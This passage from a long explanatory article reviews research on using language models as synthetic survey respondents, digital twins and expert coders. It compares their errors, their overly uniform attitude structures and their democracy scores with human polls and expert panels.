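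THESEUS missed by an average of 6.6 points per answer option over the 16 questions. The errors on some of the individual questions were very uneven:

| Question | Average error (points) |
|---|---|
| Party preferred for Congress | 1.8 |
| Trump's job approval | 2.1 |
| Statehood for Washington, DC | 8.8 |
| Deportation policy | 9.2 |
| Voting for a third-party candidate for Congress | 10.1 |
| The federal budget | 11.0 |
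| Awareness of recent events in Venezuela | 12.8 |

Morris and colleagues explain the two good results by noting that party, ideology and past vote account for more than 95% of the variation in people's answers to these questions, and that a model can learn from thousands of published poll results on Trump's approval. The American operation in Venezuela, by contrast, took place after the training data for GPT-5.4 ended. Novelty can't explain all the poor results, though, because people have argued about statehood for Washington for decades. The model also seems to do badly when people have no settled view or when the answer depends on how they think about institutions.

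Increasing the number of synthetic respondents from 500 to 5,000 should cut random sampling error by about two thirds, but the average error fell only from 6.8 to 6.7 points. Newer models, combinations of models and live news did not help either. Asking the model to reason through each person's background before answering reduced the error from about 8.0 to 6.7 points.

Morris and colleagues estimate that about 3.6 points of the 6.6-point error came from guessing people's political traits and the remaining 3.0 or so from the language model. This subtraction is doubtful because errors from two sources partly cancel. If the sources were independent, their errors would combine roughly as squares, and the model's part would be $\sqrt{6.6^2 - 3.6^2} \approx 5.5$ points. Better data on people's politics would then reduce the error by less than 3.6 points.

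In one variant, the team also asked the model to research each question and estimate the national result directly, then moved every synthetic respondent's answer towards that estimate. The method adds the same amount $d$ to each person's probability on the logit scale:

$$\text{logit}(p_i') = \text{logit}(p_i) + d.$$

Suppose two simulated people have probabilities of 20% and 60%, an average of 40%, and the direct estimate is 50%. The method targets the midpoint, 45%, and a $d$ of about 0.25 reaches it by moving the two people to 24% and 66%. This adjustment helped, especially on recent events. But it makes the result depend less on the simulated people and more on what the model can find out about public opinion, possibly including published polls.

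### Errors inside the groups

A simulation can estimate overall opinion correctly while getting every group within the population wrong. Suppose a population has equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans, and 10% of the Democrats and 90% of the Republicans approve of the president, so overall approval is 50%. A simulation that puts the groups at 24% and 76% also gets 50%, as does one that puts them at 0% and 100%.

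THESEUS made the milder kind of error, with synthetic respondents too close to an even split in all three party groups. It missed by 13.8 points among Democrats, 11.7 among Republicans and 10.4 among independents. Its errors by education were smaller, between 7.6 and 9.6 points. Ordinary polls, by contrast, are usually most reliable for large groups such as the parties and least reliable for small ones.

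Other studies have found that models make groups too uniform. In Morris's 2025 test, 85% of the synthetic Black respondents disapproved of Trump, compared with 70% of the real ones. The average error for racial and age groups was 8 points (a later summary, Verasight's *Synthetic Sampling Report IV*, gives 10), and it could reach 30 for the smallest groups. In *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, Smith (2026) reports that the digital twins in Pew's test were especially inaccurate for Republicans and Black adults, exaggerated the differences between demographic groups, and made some answers look nearly universal.

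These findings seem to conflict, but the way THESEUS builds its respondents may explain the difference. Their race, age and education come from the census, whereas separate models predict their party, ideology and past vote. If the predicted traits are less closely related than they are in real people, some synthetic Democrats will have the ideology of a Republican, and the average Democrat will look too moderate. This would explain why THESEUS did not make Black voters, young people or graduates too evenly split, a result that Morris and colleagues call paradoxical.

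Kennedy, Shor and Austin (2026) found that accuracy falls substantially for less common combinations of traits, such as Black Republicans. Models presumably have less text by such people to learn from, and in this case the stereotypes for race and party conflict. The drop in accuracy is particularly disappointing because some people had hoped that chatbots would be most useful for groups that pollsters struggle to reach.

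Predictions for individuals are even worse. In Morris's test, the simulation had about 20% of the people who disapproved of Trump approving of him. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) reports a correlation of about 0.2 between the answers of digital twins and those of the people they copied, with worse results on politics.

### Asking about a group instead of simulating its members

Jang and colleagues measured how repeated answers collapse onto a single option, which is one reason to stop simulating individuals. In *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses*, Gong, Sanders and Schneier (2026) compared simulating individuals with asking directly for a group's distribution of answers. They used 84 policy questions from the 2022 Cooperative Election Study, which had about 60,000 respondents, and divided the respondents into 20 groups by ideology,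 gender and race. For each of the 1,680 combinations of question and group, they had GPT-4o-mini answer 20 times as a member of the group. They also asked it, in a single request, what percentage of the group would choose each answer.

The single request for percentages came closer to the human distribution than simulating individuals did in 77% of the combinations. Its average distance from the human answers was 0.09, where 0 is a perfect match and 1 is the worst possible, and the distance for simulated individuals was about 0.11 higher. On a yes-or-no question, 0.09 means that the estimated percentage is 9 points off. The simulated individuals agreed with each other far too much, and the model often gave the same answer all 20 times. The percentages it stated directly had slightly too much spread, so simulation sometimes came closer when almost everyone in the real group agreed.

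The direct estimates were less accurate for conservative groups. Race and gender made little difference to overall accuracy. This seems to contradict Pew's finding about Black adults, but Gong and colleagues used only two racial categories, white and non-white. The non-white category could hide large errors for different groups that cancel out.

The size of the errors was partly predictable, which may matter more in practice. Gong and colleagues trained a statistical model to predict the error from the group and the content of the question, then tested it on questions left out of the training data. It explained 53% of the variation in the overall distance and 27% of the variation in how far the average answer was off. The same approach explained none of the variation in the errors of simulated individuals. An analyst could therefore rely on the chatbot where the expected error is small and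 survey people where it is large, though the predictions will still miss some large errors.

The study used only GPT-4o-mini, which is now an old model. The survey results came out in March 2023, before its training data ended, so it may have learned from summaries of them. An estimate of a group's answers also can't replace an interview when a researcher wants to ask follow-up questions or test whether a message changes people's minds.

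### How wrong are ordinary polls?

A synthetic poll can be useful without being perfect, because human polls also have errors. Morris and colleagues estimated a poll's unavoidable sampling error by repeatedly drawing 1,000 people at random from their survey data and measuring how far each sample fell from the full result. For an answer that 40% of people give, a simple random sample of 1,000 will be off by about 1.2 points on average. THESEUS's error was within a point of the sampling error on its two best questions and much larger on most of the others.

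Random sampling is only part of a real poll's error, however, because most people refuse to take part. Schneier on Security's *Using AI for Political Polling* (2024) notes that the share of people willing to talk to Pew by telephone fell from 36% in 1997 to 6% in 2018. Morris and colleagues say that between 0.5% and 2% of Americans now respond to a pollster's calls and texts. Even the best surveys have this problem. Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2026) reports that 86% of invited panel members answered a June 2026 survey, but the response rate was 3% after accounting for everyone who had earlier declined to join the panel or dropped out.

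The damage depends on how different the missing people are. If a share $r$ of the sample responds, the error in the average is

$$\text{bias} = (1 - r)(\bar{y}_{\text{respondents}} - \bar{y}_{\text{non-respondents}}).$$

With a response rate of 3%, almost all of the difference between respondents and non-respondents ends up as error in the result. If the two groups still differed by 4 points after weighting, the poll would be off by 3.9 points, more than twice Pew's stated margin of error of 1.8. Pollsters can't observe this difference directly, and they weight by age, education, past vote and other characteristics hoping to make it small.

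Cheap online polls, which people can join for a reward, are also vulnerable to fraud. Pew Research Center gives the example of someone with five AI bots that each complete 200 surveys a day for $1 apiece, which would bring in $30,000 a month. Dimock (2026), in *The 2026 Midterms Will Be Uniquely Difficult for Polls*, says that bogus respondents especially distort the results for Hispanic adults and young people. Pew Research Center's *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (2026) tested three screening methods and found that checking respondents against voter records increased the error, because it removed genuine people. A synthetic sample that matches such a poll may be matching answers that partly came from AI.

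Sellers of synthetic samples usually compare their products with these cheaper polls. StatSocial's *The proof behind the panel* claims an average error of 3.3 points over more than 40 studies, compared with 5 to 6 points for typical opt-in panels. If the comparison figure is right, THESEUS, at 6.6 points, was only slightly worse than a typical opt-in panel. But the average depends heavily on the choice of questions. A system that misses by 2 points on familiar political questions and by 10 on everything else would have an average error of 3.6 points if four fifths of the questions were familiar, and 8.4 if only one fifth were. StatSocial also uses published benchmarks, which may be in a model's training data.

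Research Live's *Synthetic surveys comparable to traditional research, finds study* describes a British study in which researchers asked a synthetic audience and people on survey platforms about personal finances, shopping, social media and support for Ukraine, and weighted all the results in the same way. They concluded that synthetic data could capture "central tendencies similar to real respondents". This supports using synthetic samples to estimate averages on fairly ordinary subjects, but similar averages are weak evidence of accuracy for subgroups, where most of the other studies found the largest errors.

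Polls and simulations also go wrong for different reasons. People who don't answer the phone may distort a poll on any subject, but those who do answer can say what they think about something that happened yesterday. Dimock argues that surveys measure attitudes well and that their persistent weakness is predicting who will vote. Election results test both. Even so, Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* reports that in 14 Senate races in November 2026, synthetic data missed the winning margin by 8.3 points, compared with 6.4 for averages of human polls.

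### Replacing people, or working alongside them

Some organisations rule out replacing human respondents with simulated ones. *How Pew Research Center Is – and Is Not – Using AI in Our Work* (Deane, 2026) states that real people answer all of Pew's surveys and that Pew does not use AI to create or model public opinion. 50+1 keeps simulated polls out of its averages, citing both principle and evidence of bias. It points to *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?* (2026), which compared language models' daily answers with good polls from the 2024 election campaign. Every model overestimated how favourably people viewed Kamala Harris, often by a wide margin.

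Silver Bulletin's *AI polls are fake polls* argues that the main purpose of a poll is to collect new data, and that a simulation collects none, however accurate it is. Morris and colleagues likewise call synthetic samples "predictions, not measurements of public opinion".

The companies that sell the method largely accept that they are making predictions, and argue that the predictions are good enough to use. Aaru gives its simulated people the news they would be likely to read, and Electric Twin uses its customers' data about the people they want to understand. Ben Warner, a co-founder of Electric Twin, describes the task as using what is known about some 5,000 people to predict how they would answer another question. This is a reasonable statistical problem, but it gets harder the less the new question resembles the old ones. Knowing how 5,000 people vote is probably enough to predict their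 view of the president, but it gave THESEUS little help with Venezuela.

Several researchers recommend limited uses. Morris suggests generating fake data to test computer programs, or as a baseline that makes surprising survey results stand out. Gong and colleagues expect models to be more valuable as a supplement to human surveys than as a replacement. The British study recommends synthetic samples for work done before research with people. Greenwood (2026), in *Synthetic Voters Aren't Voters*, a piece for political consultants, concedes that synthetic samples may offer useful predictions even though they differ fundamentally from human beings. But simulations can mislead preliminary work too, since Bisbee and colleagues' calculation would have led a researcher to recruit 33 people for a study that needed about 300.

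The main attraction of simulated respondents is their low cost, but making them accurate reduces the savings. The 15,000 interviews behind THESEUS would cost about $65,000 to $70,000 on Verasight's own panel. Morris and colleagues think that further training on survey data might reduce the remaining error, but for questions about new events, that would require new surveys first. The investment could still pay off for a firm that wants answers to hundreds of questions about the same population, as long as most of them resemble questions it has already asked real people.

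## Do the simulated answers fit together as human attitudes do?

Someone who only wants to know the president's approval rating can stop at the topline. Most social scientists can't, because their questions are about relationships. They ask whether people who distrust the courts also distrust scientists, or whether richer people oppose welfare more than poorer people with the same education. A silicon sample can match every percentage in a survey and still get such relationships wrong. Suppose that 100 real people and 100 simulated ones say whether they favour higher taxes and stricter border controls:

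| Real people | Favour stricter borders | Oppose stricter borders | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favour higher taxes | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| Oppose higher taxes | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

| Simulated people | Favour stricter borders | Oppose stricter borders | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favour higher taxes | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Oppose higher taxes | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

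Half the people in each table favour each policy, so polls of the real and simulated people would look identical. But real supporters of higher taxes mostly oppose stricter borders (a correlation of −0.6), while simulated supporters mostly favour them (+0.6). A campaign that used the simulation to predict people's tax views from their border views would send its tax leaflets to the wrong people. Structural validity is how well a measure reproduces such relationships, both among answers and between answers and personal traits. Complete reversals are uncommon, and far more often the simulation makes the links between attitudes stronger than they are in real people.

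### Beliefs that fit together too neatly

If you know that someone supports gun control, you can guess their view on abortion a bit better than chance, but many people hold a mixture of views. Political scientists use "constraint" to mean how well one belief predicts the others. *Synthetic personas distort the structure of human belief systems* (Barrie and Cerina, 2026) compares constraint in 28 language models with constraint in the 2024 General Social Survey. It uses 52 attitude questions and describes the simulated people by demographic traits.

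One of their two measures starts from the first principal component, which is the single weighted combination of answers that captures as much of the variation between people as possible. In American data, it often resembles a left–right scale. The measure is the share of all the variation in answers that this one scale accounts for. If every pair of the 52 questions had the same correlation $r$, the share would be

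$$\text{share} = \frac{1 + 51r}{52}.$$

The first principal component's share of the variance is 2% when the answers are unrelated, 12% when the correlation between each pair of answers, $r$, is 0.1, 41% when $r$ is 0.4 and 100% when a person's place on the scale determines every answer. The other measure, effective dependence, uses the whole correlation matrix to summarise how well the answers predict one another.

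The simulated people had substantially higher constraint than the real ones. They also lacked the weaker patterns that cut across the main one. For example, a hypothetical group might be conservative about religion and left-wing about wages. When Barrie and Cerina held the demographic traits constant, constraint fell far more for the models than for people, so much of the models' extra constraint came from the persona descriptions. In the current version of *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024), the first component accounts for 14% of the variation in real people's answers to the same survey and 43% in answers that Claude Opus 5.5 gave from demographic descriptions.

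*Answering the persona, not the person* suggests a reason. The study built each of 14,000 synthetic respondents from the traits and values of one real participant in the European Social Survey, then compared their answers to 15 attitude questions. The persona accounted for 70% of the variation in Gemini 2.5 Flash's answers and 73% in GPT-5-mini's, but only 19% in the real people's. Suppose that an answer consists of a part that follows from the persona and an individual part that is unrelated from one question to the next. The correlation between two answers is then

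$$r = s \times r_{\text{persona}},$$

where $s$ is the share of variation that the persona accounts for and $r_{\text{persona}}$ is the correlation between the two persona parts. If $r_{\text{persona}}$ is 0.6, the correlation is 0.11 when $s$ is 0.19 and 0.42 when $s$ is 0.7. A model could therefore have a perfectly good idea of how types of people differ and still make their attitudes nearly four times too closely related, simply because it leaves out what makes individuals unlike others of their type. Real individual parts are somewhat related across questions, so the true contrast is probably smaller.

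Running the prompt again does not reproduce the differences between people who fit the same persona. In the same study, the variation between runs was only 12% of the human variation that the persona could not explain.

### A psychometric audit

Psychologists have their own battery of checks for questionnaires. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Probable but Not Valid*, applied some of them to 47 ordinary language models and 14 "decision models", a new type that returns a probability for each point on a rating scale instead of text. The human data came from 263 Lithuanian employees who had answered 68 questions about their performance, their engagement with their work and their attitudes to change. Each model played the same 100 employees, using eleven facts about each, such as age, position and sector. The researchers then combined five tests into a Psychometric Similarity Score from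 0 to 1:

| Test | Weight | What a high score means |
|---|---|---|
| Answer distributions | 25% | Similar percentages chose each answer, question by question |
| Correlations | 25% | The same pairs of questions had strong or weak correlations |
| Reliability | 20% | Questions meant to measure one attitude agreed with each other as much as they did among real employees (a statistic called Cronbach's alpha) |
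| Mediation | 20% | Good attitudes to change went with good performance by way of engagement, to the same extent |
| Group differences | 10% | Gaps between groups, such as managers and other staff, ran in the same direction without exaggeration |

The real answers of the 100 employees scored 0.886 against the full 263. The 47 language models scored between 0.510 and 0.813, with a median of 0.695. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė also tested a Gaussian copula, a standard statistical method that generates artificial people from the answer percentages and pairwise correlations in real data. Fitted to the other 163 employees, it scored 0.824, about level with the best language model. The copula needs real answers to the same questionnaire, which the language models did not have.

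A sample of 100 people is too small to show which of the best models is closest to human. When the researchers scored everything against the 100 employees alone, a second set of 100 real employees averaged 0.79, and the top model got 0.84. Two real samples of that size differ a good deal on mediation and group differences, so a model can score higher than real people on those tests by luck.

The combined score also hides the problem Barrie and Cerina found, because the correlation test compares only the pattern of correlations and does not detect a uniform rise in them. When Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė examined the level separately, the average correlation between questions was 0.36 for the typical language model and 0.22 for the employees. The first component's share was 49% against 28%, and alpha was 0.88 against 0.81. Psychologists normally welcome a higher alpha because it suggests a better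 questionnaire, but here it means that the simulated employees were more consistent than the real ones. *Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research* (2026) recommends counting a structure cleaner than the human one as a failure.

In 5 of 10 product lines, the latest release scored below an earlier one by more than chance would explain, and it did not score clearly higher in any of the 10. GPT-6.1 Sol ranked last. The models did better on one broad trait. Changing a profile from ordinary employee to manager moved the typical model's scores by 0.47 standard deviations, close to the real gap of 0.46 between managers and other employees.

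Asking a model for percentages is one of the better remedies for collapsed answers. Drawing each decision model's answers at random from its stated probabilities brought the answer distributions close to the human ones, but it lowered every model's correlation score, by more than half for seven of them. The draws for different questions are independent, so a simulated employee who loves the job on one question may hate it on the next. Separate percentages for each question contain no information about which answers belong to the same person, which a researcher needs to measure correlations.

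### Whole people instead of pairs of questions

A correlation describes two questions at a time, but a respondent is a whole set of answers. Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, treated each person's 100 answers as one point and measured the distance between two people as the average difference between their answers. Their respondent coverage gap is

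$$\text{RCG} = \frac{d_{95}(\text{real} \to \text{simulated})}{d_{95}(\text{real} \to \text{real})}.$$

The numerator is the 95th percentile of the distances from each real person to the nearest simulated person. The denominator is the same percentile of the distances from each real person to the nearest other real person. If 95% of people have a real neighbour within 0.30 and a simulated one within 0.36, the gap is 0.36/0.30 = 1.2. A fresh sample of real people, used in place of the simulated one, has a gap of about 1.

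The off-support ratio measures the reverse distance, from each simulated person to the nearest real one. A ratio above 1 means some simulated people are unlike anyone in the human sample. A ratio below 1, together with a coverage gap above 1, means the simulated people cluster around a few typical profiles and leave the unusual ones unrepresented.

Kumagae and Kaneko tested six models on American respondents to the World Values Survey and the American National Election Studies. The coverage gaps were 1.20 to 1.28 on the first survey and 1.28 to 1.37 on the second. They also generated artificial respondents by drawing each answer independently from the human percentages. Nothing connects one of these respondents' answers to another, so they have no coherent views, yet they scored better than every model, with gaps of 1.16 and 1.25. A Gaussian copula had gaps of 1.04 and 1.09.

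The comparison was somewhat unfair to the models, because Kumagae and Kaneko fitted the hats and the copula to the same people they used for scoring, and most of the models were small. With a stronger model, GPT-5.4, the gap on the election survey was about the same as for the hats. The researchers also adjusted the models' answers until the percentages on each question matched the human ones. The gaps shrank to between 1.13 and 1.23, which was better than the hats but still worse than the copula, so matching the percentages was not enough to reproduce how people's answers fit together.

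Three of the models, including Llama 3.3 70B, showed the crowding pattern on both surveys. On the election survey, the other three, including GPT-5.4 nano, produced simulated respondents unlike any in the human sample.

### Musical tastes

The largest distortions are in musical taste, which has little to do with politics. In *Tastes without distinction*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1 descriptions of 9,249 respondents to a 2012 American arts survey and asked which of 17 kinds of music each person liked. They simulated each respondent 60 times, producing 554,940 sets of answers.

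The simulated people liked 40% to 46% of the genres on average, compared with 24% for real respondents. In GPT-4.1's simulation, 82% of Americans liked folk music, compared with 19% in the survey. For each of the 136 pairs of genres, Ma and colleagues also measured how strongly liking one was associated with liking or disliking the other, on a scale from 0 to 1. The average was similar for simulated people (0.247) and real ones (0.264), but the strong associations were between different pairs, and the simulated and real values were almost uncorrelated (0.06). The association between blues and classic rock was 0.40 among real people and 0.04 among simulated ones, while the association between hip-hop and bluegrass was 0.07 among real people and 0.61 among simulated ones.

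The hip-hop figure of 0.61 is a Cramér's V, which measures the strength of an association but not its direction. The simulated hip-hop fans were disproportionately non-white and the simulated bluegrass fans disproportionately white, so the figure probably means that simulated people who liked one tended not to like the other. Among real Americans, the two tastes were barely related.

Regressions on personal traits gave different results for simulated and real people. With other traits held constant, real women were 11 percentage points more likely than men to enjoy Broadway musicals, while simulated women were about 56 points more likely. Real women were also 5 points more likely than men to like country music, a gap that almost disappeared in the simulation. Real white respondents were 7 or 8 points more likely to like pop, but simulated ones were about 17 points less likely. Income had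 no clear relation to liking classical music or jazz among real people, but it did among simulated ones, a pattern resembling the 1950s division between highbrow and lowbrow tastes.

Ma and colleagues suggest that people write a lot about who is supposed to like opera and much less about the mix of music they actually listen to. That would also explain why models do better on politics, which people discuss explicitly. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that their study can't test this idea, and the three models it used are now old. Simulated answers sometimes vary with personal traits much as human answers do. *Large Language Models Substantially Compress Well-Being Dispersion* (2026) reports that models reduced the spread of well-being but largely preserved how it varies with socioeconomic position.

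### How digital twins can be 88% accurate and hardly individual

Digital twins should avoid these problems, since each is built from far more than a few demographic facts. The main public collection is *Twin-2K-500* (2025), which covers more than 2,000 Americans who each answered over 500 questions. Its twins reached 88% relative accuracy on held-out questions.

The calculation starts with ordinary accuracy. For a rating, that is one minus the gap between the twin's answer and the person's, divided by the length of the scale. If someone answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, accuracy is 1 − 1/6, or 83%. The twins averaged 72%. But people don't repeat their own answers perfectly either, and when the same participants answered the questions again, they matched their earlier answers with 81.7% accuracy. Relative accuracy is the twin's figure divided by the person's:

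$$\frac{72}{81.7} \approx 88\%.$$

For *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Tianyi Peng, Olivier Toubia and colleagues invited the same people back for 19 new studies, on subjects from hiring algorithms to luxury goods. They registered 164 outcomes in advance and gave each twin, running on GPT-4.1, its person's full set of earlier answers. They also tried telling the model less. The third column below divides their accuracy figures by 81.7%, which is only a rough guide because that ceiling comes from different questions:

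| Source of the answers | Accuracy | Rough relative accuracy | Correlation with the real people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random numbers | 0.629 | 77% | 0.001 |
| Model told nothing about the person | 0.734 | 90% | 0.080 |
| Model told 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 91% | 0.145 |
| Full digital twin | 0.748 | 92% | 0.197 |

Both results can therefore be true. A relative accuracy of around 90% sounds like a close likeness, but a model that knows nothing about anyone gets it too, by giving a sensible middling answer. A fairer measure is how much of the distance between the uninformed model and the person's own consistency the twin covers:

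$$\frac{0.748 - 0.734}{0.817 - 0.734} \approx 17\%.$$

Accuracy and correlation also measure different things. Peng and colleagues describe two people with similar demographics who rate their lack of control over life at 2 and 4 out of 7. Demographic twins might both answer 3. Full twins might answer 3 and 5, which are also off by one point each but in the right order. Correlation reflects that order, which a researcher needs in order to tell which people feel less in control. The average correlation is 0.197, about as strong as the correlation between height and intelligence.

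The study names five distortions. Insufficient individuation means that the twins varied too little, with a narrower spread than the real people on 154 of 164 outcomes. Stereotyping means that they relied on demographics, and their answers were nearly twice as close to those of the demographics-only model as to those of the people they simulated. Representation bias means that the twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate politics. The researchers classed the twins' rosier view of human nature and greater acceptance of algorithms in hiring as ideological bias. Finally, hyper-rationality appeared as perfect knowledge on factual questions that real people often got wrong.

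### Does richer information restore the structure?

Defenders of simulation can reply that these failures come from thin or badly chosen descriptions. A survey answer shows what people think about an issue but not how much they care about it. *From Caricature to Collective Artifact* (2026) argues that a persona built from survey answers turns each answer into an instruction. Party markers then dominate, and adding non-political facts did not reduce their influence. Interviews might work better because people dwell on what matters to them.

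Park and colleagues provide the strongest evidence for this reply. An AI interviewer talked to 1,052 Americans for about two hours each, and the participants also completed surveys. When Claude Opus 5.5 had both the interview and the survey answers, it matched 72.8% of people's answers to General Social Survey questions it had not seen them answer. Always choosing the most common answer matched 59.3%, and the participants matched 79.5% of their own answers two weeks later. That covers about two thirds of the distance between knowing nothing and the person's own consistency. The structure improved as well:

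| | Demographics only | Interview and survey | Real people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average correlation between two questions (ignoring sign) | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| Share of variation on the first component | 43% | 24% | 14% |
| Average correlation of attitudes with ideology (ignoring sign) | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| Spread of answers, relative to real people | 0.70 | 0.87 | 1 |

Richer information closed a median of 53.5% of the gap across eight distortions but eliminated none of them. Hyper-rationality in games played for real money did not decrease at all. The remaining errors are large enough to matter. An average correlation of 0.21 instead of 0.12 would make one attitude seem to explain about three times as much of the variation in another as it really does, because the explained share is the square of the correlation.

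Other teams have had less success with interviews. In a study by Prolific, which sells access to human participants, interview transcripts only halved the loss of variation, according to Research Live's *Synthetic respondents can’t replace human measurement, finds Prolific study*.

The difference between Park's results and Peng's probably comes more from the questions than from the models, since Peng and colleagues found no clear improvement with GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro. Park and colleagues removed questions that overlapped with the interviews and surveys, but the remaining questions were still similar in kind. They estimated that the interviews directly contained the answer to about one question in ten and gave grounds for inferring about four in ten more. Peng's twins worked from personality tests and economic choices and had to predict reactions to unfamiliar material.

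Fine-tuning, which is further training on a set of examples, shows the same dependence. Park and colleagues trained an open-weight model, Qwen3.5-27B, on other participants' interviews, surveys and answers to the target questions. It matched 75.2% of answers and closed 69.3% of the distortion gap. The same training with demographics in place of the interviews and surveys closed only 28%. Peng and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the Twin-2K-500 answers, which did not include the new questions, and the fine-tuned model did no better than the ordinary version.

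In Park's study, gradient-boosted decision trees, an ordinary statistical method, matched 72.6% of answers when trained on the other participants, about the same as Claude. Unlike the trees, Claude didn't need anyone's answers to the target questions, so it could also simulate replies to a question that no survey has asked.

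## Can a chatbot stand in for a panel of experts?

Few members of the public could say how independent Niger's opposition parties are of its government, or how a small Austrian party would protect rivers. Social scientists therefore put such questions to specialists rather than polling the public. Some now ask a chatbot instead of specialists, and they ask it directly rather than having it simulate survey respondents.

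### What an expert survey measures

V-Dem (Varieties of Democracy), a research project at the University of Gothenburg, asks country specialists questions such as whether the media are biased against the opposition. The answers run from 0, where the media cover only the official party, to 4, where they cover all newsworthy parties more or less impartially. About six specialists score each question for each country. V-Dem uses a statistical model to correct for specialists who are unusually lenient or read the scale differently, and publishes a range along with each score.

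The range matters because specialists disagree much more about some countries than others. Weidmann, Faulborn and García (2025) calculated in *Large Language Models Are Democracy Coders with Attitudes* that the standard deviation between coders in 2023 averaged about 0.25 points for Switzerland and Denmark and about 1.25 for Rwanda and Libya. Coders tended to disagree more about poorer and less democratic countries.

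A panel is better than one specialist because its members make partly different mistakes. If the errors of any two members have a correlation of $\rho$, then $n$ members are worth

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. At a correlation of 0.2, six experts are worth three. Now suppose that someone runs one model 100 times. All the runs come from the same weights, so their errors might have a correlation of 0.95, and the 100 runs would be worth 1.05 experts. The spread of the 100 answers doesn't show how far specialists disagree either, for the same reason that it doesn't show how far the public does.

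### Models as democracy coders

Weidmann and colleagues asked GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B to score 171 countries for 2023 on 53 V-Dem indicators, using V-Dem's own questions and answer scales. The prompts named each country but gave no other information about it. This cost less than €150, while human coders would probably have cost several tens of thousands. GPT-4o refused to answer 5 of the 9,063 questions, and Llama refused 129, or 1.4%.

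The average correlation with V-Dem's scores was 0.64 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for Llama. Weidmann and colleagues calculated the correlation separately for each country, across its 53 scores, so it measures how well a model distinguishes a country's stronger institutions from its weaker ones. It doesn't measure whether the model ranks countries correctly, or whether its scores are too high or too low overall.

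GPT-4o scored countries 0.28 points lower than V-Dem's experts on average, and its score was lower than theirs for about 80% of countries. Llama scored countries 0.5 points higher on average, and its score was higher for 97% of them. Both models came close to V-Dem where its coders agreed with each other but differed more where the coders disagreed, so they were least useful for the countries that are hardest to code. Weidmann and colleagues call the models' tendencies to score high or low political "attitudes" and avoid the word "error" because nobody knows the true scores. Some political scientists suspect that psychological biases have skewed V-Dem's own ratings.

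Averaging the two models left the scores 0.11 above the experts', because GPT-4o scored 0.28 too low and Llama 0.50 too high. Weidmann and colleagues see promise in such combinations, provided that someone first measures whether each model scores too high or too low. In *JEV versus LLMs*, Denney and DiGiuseppe (2026) repeated the task with three newer models, and all of them scored below the experts, by 0.09 to 0.17 points. Averaging any of these with GPT-4o would still give scores that are too low. Averaging GPT-4o with Llama also barely changed the correlation, which was 0.64 for the pair and 0.63 for GPT-4o alone in Denney and DiGiuseppe's recalculation.

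The newer models did not agree much better with V-Dem. GPT-6 Luna, a low-cost OpenAI model run without reasoning, matched the experts' exact score 52% of the time, compared with 49% for GPT-4o. Both models had a correlation of 0.63. A decision model called JEV had the highest correlation, at 0.68. Stronger models that reason before answering might do better.

### Placing politicians and parties

Political scientists also use expert judgements to place politicians and parties on a scale from left to right. Wu, Nagler and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Can Be Used to Estimate the Latent Positions*, tried this with ChatGPT and the US senators of 2019 to 2021. When they asked for a ranked list, they got partial lists, inconsistent ones or refusals. So they asked which of two senators was more conservative, for all 5,151 possible pairs, and turned the answers into scores with the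 Bradley–Terry model:

$$\ln \frac{P(i \text{ beats } j)}{P(j \text{ beats } i)} = \lambda_i - \lambda_j.$$

Here $\lambda_i$ is senator $i$'s score. A senator whose score is 1 higher than a colleague's should be judged the more conservative of the two about 73% of the time. The software finds the scores that best fit all the answers.

The scores had a correlation of 0.967 with DW-NOMINATE, the standard scale, which political scientists compute from senators' votes. But the prompt gave each senator's party, and the parties are so far apart that party alone would produce a high correlation. The correlation was 0.838 among Democrats and 0.649 among Republicans. The two scales differ partly because they measure different things. Mitch McConnell, the Republican leader, was the second most conservative senator by ChatGPT's answers but the 38th by votes. The chatbot's scores also predicted 1,110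 political activists' rankings of the senators better than DW-NOMINATE did. They seem to measure a senator's reputation among people who follow politics, which is closer to what an expert survey measures than a voting record is.

Results for European parties are similar. Denney and DiGiuseppe gave models only the names and countries of two parties and asked which was further right. Across eight European election years from 1984 to 2019, the resulting scales correlated with expert placements at an average of 0.84 for GPT-6 Luna and 0.76 for the open-weight Qwen3.8-27B.

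Models do better when they are given the text to score. In Gaël Le Mens and Aina Gallego's "asking and averaging" method, a model goes through a document sentence by sentence, scoring the relevant sentences and skipping the others, and the researcher averages the scores. Denney and DiGiuseppe report that GPT-4o's scores for 18 British party manifestos correlated with expert coding at 0.98 on economic policy and 0.94 on social policy. For 36 European Parliament speeches about coal subsidies, the correlation with crowd workers' coding was 0.93.

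Corti and Siraj (2026), in *How Green Is Your Manifesto?*, applied the method to the 2024 European elections with models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. For 25 parties, they could compare the models' average with the Chapel Hill Expert Survey, in which specialists place European parties on policy scales. The rank correlation was 0.82 for environmental protection and 0.86 for climate change, but the models placed parties 0.74 and 0.83 points greener than the experts did on a 0-to-5 scale. Corti and Siraj think this is mainly because the models scored what parties promise in their manifestos, while the experts judged what parties do. If so, the models may have read the manifestos correctly, but their scores would still overstate how green the parties' conduct is.

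### Judgement or recall?

A high correlation between a model's scores and specialists' scores could mean that the model weighs evidence as a specialist would, or that its training data included the specialists' published scores. Weidmann and colleagues chose V-Dem's 2023 scores because V-Dem released them after both models' training data ended. But the 2022 scores were already public, and only 877 of the 9,041 scores that Denney and DiGiuseppe compared had changed since then. A model that repeated the 2022 scores would therefore have been right about 90% of the time.

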